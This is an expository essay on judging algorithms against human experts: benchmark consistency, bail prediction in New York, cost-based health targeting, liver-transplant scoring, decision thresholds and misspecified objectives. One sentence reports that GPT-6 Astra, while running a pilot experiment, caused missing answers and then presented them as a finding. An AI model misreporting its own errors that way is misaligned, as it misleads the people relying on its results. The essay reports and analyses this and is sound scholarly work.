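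Answers to causal questions are even harder to grade, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

### Being right every time

All these scores are averages, so they are weak evidence of whether a system would give the same answer again. A language model might not, though a fixed formula would. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is shown a picture and has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground with no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest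 Questions*).

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variations, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Each of the five solved every group of questions at least once in four attempts, so most of their failures came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

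An error rate of 3% is easy to overlook on a single question, but on a round of 148 stops, a program with that rate would misread four or five of the customers' delivery notes, and the dispatcher would not know which.

The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong. Google says in its announcement, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, that models have improved significantly on the exam over six months. But models are also inconsistent in professional work. On a test of finding figures in real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK.

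People are inconsistent too. In one experiment, Brodeur and colleagues compared estimates of the probability of disease from 553 doctors, nurses and physician assistants with 100 runs of each model on the same cases. The clinicians' estimates varied much more than the models' did. However, the experiment compared differences between people with differences between runs of the same model, so it does not show how often a single clinician would change their estimate for the same case. Variation between clinicians still matters to patients, who usually see whichever doctor is on duty.

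### Work without an answer key

Many professional tasks have no answer that a grader can look up. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, including designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch AI graded the results against the list of requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task over to a model.

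In October 2026 the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output-length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a cluttered graph where a human designer made a simple one.

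Newer models have produced similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. This comparison is less reliable as a measure of human performance than the hospital study, because the standard is based on what Epoch expects of its staff rather than on measurements of their work. The people setting the standard also know the job well and may have reasons to be strict about who or what takes it over.

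Across these tests, the AI systems' advantage is clearest where an answer key exists. Language models no longer need someone to list the relevant facts or narrow the answer to a few options, so they have moved Meehl's line a long way. But researchers still need something to check the answers against to show that a model is better than an expert.

The way researchers choose tests may explain part of the pattern. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, which a program can grade as a success or a failure, and leave out messy work. But Epoch's results suggest that models are also worse at messy work. The same organisation graded all the tasks, and the models did better on well-defined ones such as coding and data analysis than on those that called for judgement. Training probably contributes, since developers can reward a model automatically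 on tasks that a program can check.

The range of tasks that AI systems can do well also changes. Epoch removed making a basic chart from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. A chart has no answer key, but colleagues can generally agree on whether a simple one is good enough, much more easily than they can agree on whether a research plan is worth a year of somebody's time.

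## Comparing an algorithm with judges whose decisions shaped the data

When an algorithm is compared with judges on bail, the judges' own decisions determine which outcomes are known. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges are supposed to base this on one prediction, whether the defendant would fail to appear in court, which simplifies the comparison. But courts can record only whether released defendants appear, and nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come to court.

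This problem is called selective labels, because outcomes are recorded only for the cases that earlier decision-makers treated in a certain way. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; journal version 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found ways to reduce it using the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of defendants, and 15% of those released failed to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues call this outcome "crime" for convenience, so their best-known result, that an algorithm could cut crime by about a quarter, refers to missed court dates.

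Their algorithm used gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree is a short flow chart of questions about a defendant, and the method adds up the predictions of many trees, fitting each new one to the errors of the earlier ones. The algorithm used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier failures to appear. It did not use race. The researchers trained it on released defendants and tested it on cases left out of the training.

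### What accuracy on released defendants leaves open

A common test of such an algorithm pairs a released defendant who failed to appear with one who did appear, and measures how often the algorithm gave the first a higher risk. This algorithm did so about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is unremarkable, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial risk tools that scored between 64% and 73% on the same measure, although on different defendants.

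The score also doesn't show whether the algorithm would improve anyone's decisions. Even a very accurate algorithm could not help judges who already ranked defendants perfectly, while a weak algorithm could help judges who decided by tossing a coin.

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore looked at how judges treated the defendants the algorithm ranked as riskiest to release. Judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. This finding doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. It also makes it unlikely that the judges had noticed reassuring facts about most of these defendants that were missing from the algorithm's data.

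But releasing someone with a 56% chance of missing court doesn't prove that a judge made a mistake. A stay in jail averaged about two months in New York City, and a judge who thinks a stay that long does great harm might knowingly accept the risk and detain only people who seem even riskier. Checking this directly would require the judges' own estimates of risk, which nobody recorded.

### Whom stricter judges jail

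Comparing strict and lenient judges provides an indirect check. Defendants get whichever judge is on duty, so the pairing is close to random. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who sat in the same courthouse in the same month, on the same day of the week, and found no sign that strict judges saw riskier defendants than lenient ones.

They then divided the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the judges differed only in how much risk they would accept, the stricter group should also have detained the riskiest people whom the most lenient group would have released. By the algorithm's ranking, all the extra detainees could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. The rest came from throughout the range of risk.

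The stricter judges might still have had useful information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. They hypothetically jailed the riskiest of them, as ranked by the algorithm, until the share in jail matched that of a stricter group of judges. They then counted how many of the remaining defendants had failed to appear in court. The researchers knew every outcome they needed because all of these defendants had actually been released.

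Jailing more people reduces missed court dates, because people in jail cannot miss them. The fair comparison is therefore between the algorithm and judges who jail the same number of people. The table compares both with the most lenient group of judges.

| Judges, by leniency | Extra defendants jailed (percentage points) | Fall in failures to appear | Fall if the algorithm had chosen the same number | Extra jailing the algorithm needs for the judges' fall |
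|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second group | 6.6 | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 |
| Third group | 9.6 | 13.7% | 26.9% | 4.2 |
| Fourth group | 13.5 | 20.6% | 34.9% | 6.8 |
| Strictest group | 22.3 | 30.7% | 49.8% | 11.2 |

The algorithm achieved the same result as the judges with at most about half as many extra detentions. Noise in the judges' decisions seems to be part of the reason, because a model of those decisions also outperformed the judges, as Goldberg's models outperformed his psychologists.

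The comparison assumes that the most lenient judges were not unusually good at sensing danger. If they were, the people they released would be safer than their records suggested, and the algorithm would get credit for the judges' skill. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a second algorithm only on people whom the lenient judges had released, then using it to predict how people released by stricter judges would behave. If the lenient judges had this skill, the stricter judges' defendants should have failed to appear more often than predicted, but they did not.

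The method also depends on judges disagreeing. If every judge detains the same kind of defendant, even the most lenient judge's record can't supply the missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) addresses this situation, in which agreement may reflect expertise or a shared error.

### Simulating a full replacement

In the comparison so far, the algorithm has only jailed additional defendants. Replacing every decision would also mean releasing people whom judges had detained. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a rule that ranks all defendants by predicted risk and detains the riskiest first. The rule led to 24.7% fewer failures to appear at the judges' release rate, or could jail 41.8% fewer people while keeping failures to appear at the judges' level. Both figures assume that judges would follow every recommendation.

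They also rely on estimated outcomes for people whom the judges jailed but the rule would release. Kleinberg and colleagues gave these people the failure rate of released defendants with similar records, which is correct only if the judges were not using important facts missing from the data. In their example, judges see gang tattoos on some young defendants, know that these are a bad sign, and never release anyone who has one. The released young people therefore all lack tattoos, so their good behaviour makes the jailed ones look safer than they are.

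The researchers tested how much this could matter. For each level of risk, they used the borrowed failure rate only up to the share of defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, and assumed a higher rate beyond it. When they tripled the rate beyond that share, the rule still reduced failures to appear by 18.4%. In the worst case, everyone beyond that share would have failed to appear. The paper reports gains in that case of 14.4% fewer failures or 18.5% fewer people jailed, although the rates it gives imply only about 7.5% and 11%. The rule keeps some advantage on either set of figures, partly because much of the gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released and whose behaviour is therefore on record.

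The judges in this comparison already had some statistical help from a local non-profit, which gave them a recommendation based on six facts, such as whether the defendant had a telephone and whether anyone was expected to come to court in support. Logistic regression, an older method, would have achieved about four fifths of the algorithm's gain. That matters because, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most risk tools now in use are older formulas of that sort.

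Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the simulation with 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban US counties. In these data, "crime" covers both failure to appear and re-arrest. The rule reduced crime by 18.8% at the same release rate, or jailing by 24.5% at the same crime rate.

### Other aims a judge may have

A judge who looks inaccurate may be pursuing a legitimate aim that is missing from the measure used to assess the decision. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias. In sentencing, for example, a formula might predict reoffending better than a judge does, but the judge also has to consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, so the formula's better predictions would not show that the judge's sentences were wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail because the law gives judges a much narrower task there.

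Although New York told judges to consider only failure to appear, they might have released someone likely to miss court in order to keep a cell for someone likely to hurt people. The simulated rule would then reduce missed court dates but increase violence. Kleinberg and colleagues found that, with the release rate unchanged, the rule trained on failure to appear also led to 11% fewer re-arrests overall, 15% fewer for violent crime, and 13% fewer for murder, rape and robbery. A judge who cared about any mixture of these outcomes would therefore still have done better with the rule.

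However, the size of each gain depended heavily on which outcome the algorithm predicted. When the researchers trained it to predict murder, rape and robbery instead, re-arrests for those crimes fell by 57%, but failures to appear fell by only 3%.

Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether the rule made racial disparities worse. Black defendants made up 49% of all defendants and 57% of those whom judges jailed. Under the rule, their share of the jail population rose to 60%, while the Hispanic share fell slightly. The researchers then ranked each group separately and had the rule stop detaining Black and Hispanic defendants once it had jailed as many of them as the judges had. Failures to appear still fell by 24.6%, almost the same as without this limit.

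Matching the judges' racial disparity is a low standard, though. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to the disparate impact of the release decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues also tried a stricter limit, under which each group's share of the jail population matched its share of all defendants. Failures to appear still fell by 23%. On these figures, reducing the disparity would give up little of the algorithm's reduction in missed court dates, but someone would have to decide to impose the limit.

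Other aims were harder to check, because the data did not include defendants' jobs or families. A judge may hesitate to jail a single parent, for example, whatever the law says about the purpose of bail. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that judges who were given statistical guidelines in a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia moved towards them, which would be odd if the judges were already achieving their aims. But the judges might have followed the guidelines because they were official.

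### Testing judges one at a time

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asked how much anyone can conclude without knowing a judge's aims or private information. Kleinberg and colleagues had pooled the judges' decisions. According to Rambachan, their conclusions require that all judges have the same preferences and equally good private information, and that those preferences don't vary with the defendant's characteristics. Rambachan dropped these assumptions and examined the 25 busiest judges separately.

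Without any assumptions, such a test cannot find a mistake. If any recorded fact about a defendant can affect how much a judge minds detaining them, each kind of defendant can have a different threshold for detention, and any pattern of decisions can be justified. If the people in jail might have behaved in any way had they been released, the judge might have predicted perfectly who would miss court. Rambachan therefore assumed that only a few facts, such as race and age, affect how much a judge minds detaining someone, and that the others can affect only the judge's prediction. Lenient judges' records then limit how risky the people in jail could have been.

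An invented example shows how the test works. Take 100 defendants of the same race and age group whose records suggest low risk. The most lenient judges release 90 of them, and nine of those miss court. Even if the other ten would all have missed court, the total would be at most 19. A stricter judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 60, of whom six miss court. Because the two groups are similar, the total for this group should also be at most 19, so no more than 13 of the 40 people this judge jailed, or about 33%, would have missed court.

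Suppose the same judge also releases some defendants of that race and age group who have worse records, and 45% of them fail to appear. If the judge predicts accurately and releases everyone below some risk threshold, any released group's average risk must be at or below the threshold, and any jailed group's must be at or above it. The threshold would have to be at least 45% and at most 33%, which is impossible. The judge's private information could not explain these decisions, because both averages already reflect it.

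Rambachan found contradictions of this kind for at least 20% of the 25 judges when race and age could affect their preferences, and for at least 32% when race and the seriousness of the charge could. These are minimum figures because the test detects only mistakes that no private information could explain. The judges who failed it treated high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike, and their clearest errors all involved people in the riskiest or safest fifth.

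The result still depends on which facts can affect a judge's preferences. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, acknowledge that unrecorded family circumstances could distort the test's result if they made a defendant more likely to miss court and also made detention more harmful. A single parent with nobody to look after the children on the day of the hearing may be such a case.

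A rule also won't necessarily decide better than judges who make mistakes. Rambachan simulated a rule that replaced the judges who had failed the test, but only for the riskiest and safest fifths of defendants. It did at least as well as the judges at every weight Rambachan tried for the harm of jailing someone who would have come to court, and up to 20% better at some. When a rule replaced all of a judge's decisions, the results ranged from clear improvements to a loss of up to 25%, depending on that weight.

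Rambachan weights the two possible errors, jailing someone who would have appeared in court and releasing someone who does not appear, so that the weights add up to 1. Rambachan and Ludwig report that fully replacing judges with the algorithm brought no improvement, or made things worse, when the weight on unnecessary detention was between 0.3 and 0.8. Across that range, an unnecessary detention goes from a little under half as bad as the other error to four times as bad. Many people's views probably fall within it.

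These percentages compare worst cases, because how jailed defendants would have behaved if released is known only within limits. A 25% loss therefore means only that the rule's results could be that much worse. The rule may also discard useful private information about defendants in the middle of the range, where the test found no mistakes.

Kleinberg and colleagues did not need to put a value on the harm of detention, because they held either the release rate or the number of failures to appear fixed. Designing a rule that also sets the release rate does require such a value. Their results are therefore compatible with Rambachan's. Both support the finding that some judges jailed people who were safer than others they released, though Rambachan's rest on weaker assumptions. The simulated gains from replacing every decision are less certain, because they depend on how the jailed defendants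 would have behaved if released.

The evidence also comes from a particular court at a particular time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed results across studies that compare algorithms with judges. In New York, a 2019 reform changed the rules for when judges can set bail, so judges there may now be making different mistakes from those in the data.

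## Choosing the outcome to predict and the threshold for action

Kleinberg and colleagues could take the outcome to predict from New York's bail law. Most organisations have to choose one themselves, and they often choose something they already record. A system can then predict that outcome accurately and still pick the wrong people.

### Predicting cost in place of need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients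 at a large academic hospital.

The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. It did not use race. For its programme, the hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Across the range of scores, they also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

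This happens because hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to find transport, time off work or childcare. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination by doctors and to Black patients' distrust of the health system. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

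In an invented example, two patients each need $10,000 of care next year. One gets all of it, while the other can't easily reach a clinic and gets only $8,000 worth. A perfect forecast of cost therefore scores them at $10,000 and $8,000. If the programme's cut-off is $9,000, only the first gets a nurse. The second, who gets 80% of the care they need, would have to be ill enough to need $11,250 of care to qualify. Better data would not help, because the forecast of cost is already perfect.

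To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same patients, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm ranked highest. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
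|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but none did badly on the others. Accuracy alone could have justified choosing any of the three, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first to the last.

Under the original software, 17.7% of the patients automatically identified for the programme were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that the share would be 46.5% without the bias, which is the study's best-known figure. To get this estimate, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation uses patients' actual health, which cannot be known in advance, so the 26.7% is a better guide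 to what a new target can achieve.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients of its own and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the data and the training method but changed the target to an index combining health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

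Predicting cost made some sense, because the programme partly aimed to save money and the Society of Actuaries had used cost as its measure of accuracy when it evaluated ten leading algorithms. A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Even a perfect measure of illness would not always identify the patients a nurse can help most, because they are not necessarily the sickest.

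### Predicting the benefit of a liver transplant

The British system for allocating donated livers is meant to close that gap by predicting benefit directly. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that, before 2018, a liver went first to a transplant centre chosen by geography, and within the centre to a patient chosen by estimated need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, then introduced a national ranking of patients for livers from donors who had died of brain injury. According to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aims were to gain more years of life from each liver and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

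For most adults, the ranking depends on the Transplant Benefit Score:

expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

This is a better question than how ill someone is, because answering it means comparing what would happen under each action. But the score doesn't count anything after the fifth year.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a liver goes to the patient who would gain the most years of life over the next five years. A woman of 30 would live for 4 of those years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, so she scores 0.7. A man of 62 would live for 2.5 without a transplant and 4.2 with one, so he scores 1.7 and gets the liver. Over their whole lives, however, the transplant would give her 30 extra years and him 12. The ranking reverses when the horizon changes, even though every forecast is correct. The five-year cap also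 shrinks the differences in how long recipients live after a transplant, so if most survive five years, the ranking depends mainly on who would die soonest without one.

Seven patient organisations made this criticism in April 2025 in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review*. They say that the scheme used a five-year period because longer-term data were lacking when it began, and that this underestimates the benefit to younger people. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in a patient's twenties or thirties. The statement also quotes a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that the score predicts more benefit as patients get older. Some older patients too healthy to qualify for the waiting list would outscore many younger ones in urgent need.

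Extending the horizon is difficult. In a 2021 methods paper, NHS Blood and Transplant reported that few patients are still waiting after two years, because most have received a liver, died or left the list. Those who receive one also tend to be the sickest, so data from the patients who remain overestimate survival without a transplant. Its statisticians had to adjust for this, and for the later years they replaced the observed survival curve with an estimate drawn partly from other registries. A 20-year forecast would need much more guesswork of this kind.

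More data would not settle whether the score should count every future year of life. Doing so favours the young, and some people think that a patient of 62 has as strong a claim to be saved as one of 30. The scheme had redirected livers from younger to older patients and evened out mortality across ages, which is a gain by that standard. PSC Support and the other charities accept that fewer people now die waiting, but they also want the score to count quality of life, since some patients wait for years with infections or with itching so severe that they can barely sleep.

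The official response has been slow. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and a formal review of the whole scheme followed. In *NLOS*, a response to a draft of the review in September 2025, PSC Support welcomes the recommendations that the score should stop using age as an unadjusted variable, take account of quality of life and allow appeals. It also complains that changes agreed more than five years earlier had not taken effect. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review committee had finished and that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, a co-author of the study by Attia and colleagues, would lead implementation. The announcement gave no date for a new scheme, so the redesign was still to come at the start of 2026.

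### Deriving the threshold

A donated liver goes to the highest-ranked suitable patient, so nobody has to decide what score is high enough. Where supply is less limited, somebody has to choose the level of risk at which to act, and the best level depends on the costs of two errors. Acting on a case that would have turned out well is a false alarm, or false positive, with cost C_FP. Failing to act on a case that turns out badly is a miss, or false negative, with cost C_FN. Each cost is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for that case.

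If the predicted risk is r, acting has an expected cost of (1 − r) × C_FP and not acting has an expected cost of r × C_FN. Acting is therefore better when

(1 − r) × C_FP < r × C_FN

which rearranges to

r > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for action is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

A delivery firm might predict the chance that nobody is home and send the parcel to a locker when that chance is high enough. A false alarm makes a customer who was home walk to the locker, while a miss wastes the driver's time. In this example, the predicted chance is 60% for 100 of 1,000 parcels, 30% for 300 and 5% for 600, and these predictions are exactly right. The last two columns of the table count each false alarm as one unit of loss.

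| Threshold | Sent to a locker | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if the errors are equally bad | Total cost if a miss is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 120 | 160 | 520 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 250 | 30 | 280 | 370 |

With the same predictions, the firm should send either 100 or 400 parcels to lockers, depending on how much a driver's time matters relative to a customer's walk. As with the road crossings in the routing example, the firm's records can show how many minutes a driver loses but not how many minutes it is worth losing to spare a customer the walk.

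The disagreement over bail in New York has the same form. Rambachan's two weights add up to 1, so the weight on unnecessary detention equals the threshold for detaining someone. A judge who sets that weight at 0.3 should detain anyone with more than a 30% chance of missing court, and one who sets it at 0.8 should detain only people with more than an 80% chance.

This rule assumes that an error does the same harm to everyone. A wheelchair user may find the trip to the locker much harder than a neighbour, so the firm should require a higher risk before sending that customer's parcel there, even if its predictions for the two are identical. Leaving a legitimate aim out of the calculation (an omitted payoff) can therefore make a sound threshold look like a mistake.

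### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, think these problems are serious enough to cast doubt on a whole class of systems. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition covers bail algorithms but excludes traffic forecasts, which concern journeys rather than individuals, and software that applies a written welfare rule.

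They chose eight consequential systems, in areas such as criminal justice, lending and hiring, from 387 reports, articles and web pages. They then drew up seven objections and found at least partial evidence that each one applied to all eight systems. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developers and the organisations using them justify the claim that the systems do no harm.

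Besides the mismatch between the target and what people care about, another objection is that a good prediction does not show which action would help. A university may correctly predict that two students will drop out, one because of failing grades and the other because of a planned move to another city. Tutoring might keep the first but will do little for the second. Kleinberg and colleagues had argued earlier that many policy problems need only a prediction, as when someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only the chance of rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real policy problem of this kind. Unlike carrying an umbrella, which does not affect the weather, policy decisions usually change the outcome being predicted.

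A third objection is that a single threshold can be unfair between groups, even when the risk estimates are exactly right. Suppose the system flags anyone with a risk above 50%. In group A, half the people have a 60% risk and half a 20% risk. In group B, a fifth have a 60% risk and the rest 20%. Among people who would have turned out well, the system wrongly flags 33% in group A and 11% in group B. Making those rates equal would require different thresholds for the two groups, or deliberately less accurate predictions for one of them. Wang and colleagues regard this as a political choice that better software cannot remove.

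Their remaining objections are that the training data may not match the people a system is used on, that individual lives are hard to predict, that people change their behaviour to get a better score, and that a proper appeals process reduces the savings. To show that prediction is hard, they cite a study of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending from 137 features. COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no experience of criminal justice, and a simple formula with two features did about as well.

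Redesign can answer some of these objections better than others. No redesign can equalise every measure of fairness when groups really differ in risk. But the mismatch in the health programme shrank by 84% on one measure when the researchers changed the target. Some mismatch always remains, as Wang and colleagues would say, but how much remains matters to the patients.

Results from deployed systems are also mixed. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-guided advice to students raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropouts seems to have had little or no effect. This contrast is a stronger reason to require evidence about outcomes from each system than to presume against all of them.

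### Holding human decisions to the same standard

The main reply is that somebody has to decide anyway, and human decisions have many of the same flaws. Wang and colleagues themselves accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that people can exercise it without stating a goal. Written rules are more explicit, but officials often leave the goals vague and never test whether the rules achieve them. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing an algorithm with the "bureaucratic counterfactual", which is what the organisation would do without it. Their example is American housing vouchers, where the priority categories mix concern for people's health with preferences for locals and ideas about who deserves help.

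A conventional priority rule can also disadvantage young patients. Until December 2026, children in the UK waiting for a heart transplant ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), children were waiting five times longer than adults, and NHS Blood and Transplant changed the rule after pressure from doctors and families.

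The health programme allows a more direct comparison, because doctors had a say in who joined it. They saw details from each patient's records and could enrol people whom the score had underrated. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health among the same patients would have given 26.9%. The doctors corrected little of the bias, though they may have had other reasons for their choices, including practical limits on who could join.

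Such flaws are also harder to find in human decisions. The researchers could trace the problem in the health programme because the software had a stated target and a recorded score for every patient. Rambachan could detect New York judges' mistakes only indirectly, because nobody had recorded the judges' estimates of risk. If a doctor unconsciously favoured patients who had already had a lot of care, there would be no stated target to inspect.

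This advantage depends on access. Obermeyer and colleagues call their data unusual, because most companies keep their algorithms private, and the liver charities complain that patients cannot see how much weight each factor has in the score. A shared formula also repeats its mistake wherever it is used. The choice of cost as a target affected patients across the country, whereas one doctor's mistake affects one practice, and other doctors may not make it.

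Wang and colleagues answer part of the reply by questioning the alternatives considered. Officials could test their rules, and simple formulas that people can work out by hand are often about as accurate as machine learning. Such a formula would be easier to explain to a patient who wants to appeal, but it would still need an outcome to predict and a threshold for action.

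## What happens to the values left out of an objective

A system that chooses actions can do more damage than one that only makes predictions, because it can often raise its score by using up something its objective leaves out. A health system that predicts cost instead of need picks the wrong patients, but the prediction does not itself make anyone sicker. A route planner that minimises only travel time, however, will route people across any number of dangerous roads to save one more minute. Economists have analysed a version of this problem in how employers pay people.

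### Paying for what is easy to measure

Supporters of paying teachers by their students' test scores expect them to work harder. Critics expect them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built a model in which both sides can be right. Teachers have limited attention, so a reward for one task can draw effort away from the others.

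If the employer can measure one task perfectly and another not at all, the best bonus per unit of measured work is, in simplified notation,

B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose an hour of test practice is worth 10 and an hour of class discussion is worth 16. If the practice displaces half an hour of discussion, the bonus should be 10 − 8 = 2. If it displaces a whole hour, the formula gives −6, so the school should not reward test practice at all, even though it is useful and the tests are accurate. If practice makes discussion easier to teach, d is negative and the bonus should be more than 10.

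In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result, a builder is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without some of these. For a fixed wage, the builder is content to work a certain number of hours and divide them as the owner asks. But if the owner adds even a small bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed pays better than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends no time on care. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. The result is this extreme because the model assumes that an hour on either task is equally tiring.

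Employers can also put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another, and pay large bonuses only in the first. Or they can give the worker a stake in what is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. That fits the theory, since a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value.

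The fixed wage works because people will do some useful work without a bonus for it, whereas a data-driven optimiser gives no weight to anything missing from its objective.

### A model with a shared limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to values left out of an objective. It describes the state of the world with L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something a person cares about. True value, U, rises with every attribute. The attributes share limited resources, so they cannot all be as high as the person would like, and each has a minimum.

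The person gives the system an objective, Û, that depends on only J of the L attributes, with J < L. The remaining attributes are unmodelled values. The system then changes the state gradually, staying within the resource limit, until Û is as high as possible.

Their example is a social-media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). True value is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and screens have limited space, which the model represents with the constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers choose A + B as the objective.

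Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the feed starts in chronological order, with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7. The table shows what happens as the system raises A and B equally.

| A, B, C, D | Objective (A + B) | True value (A + B + C + D) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3, 3, 6.4, 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6, 6, 3.74, 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
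| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

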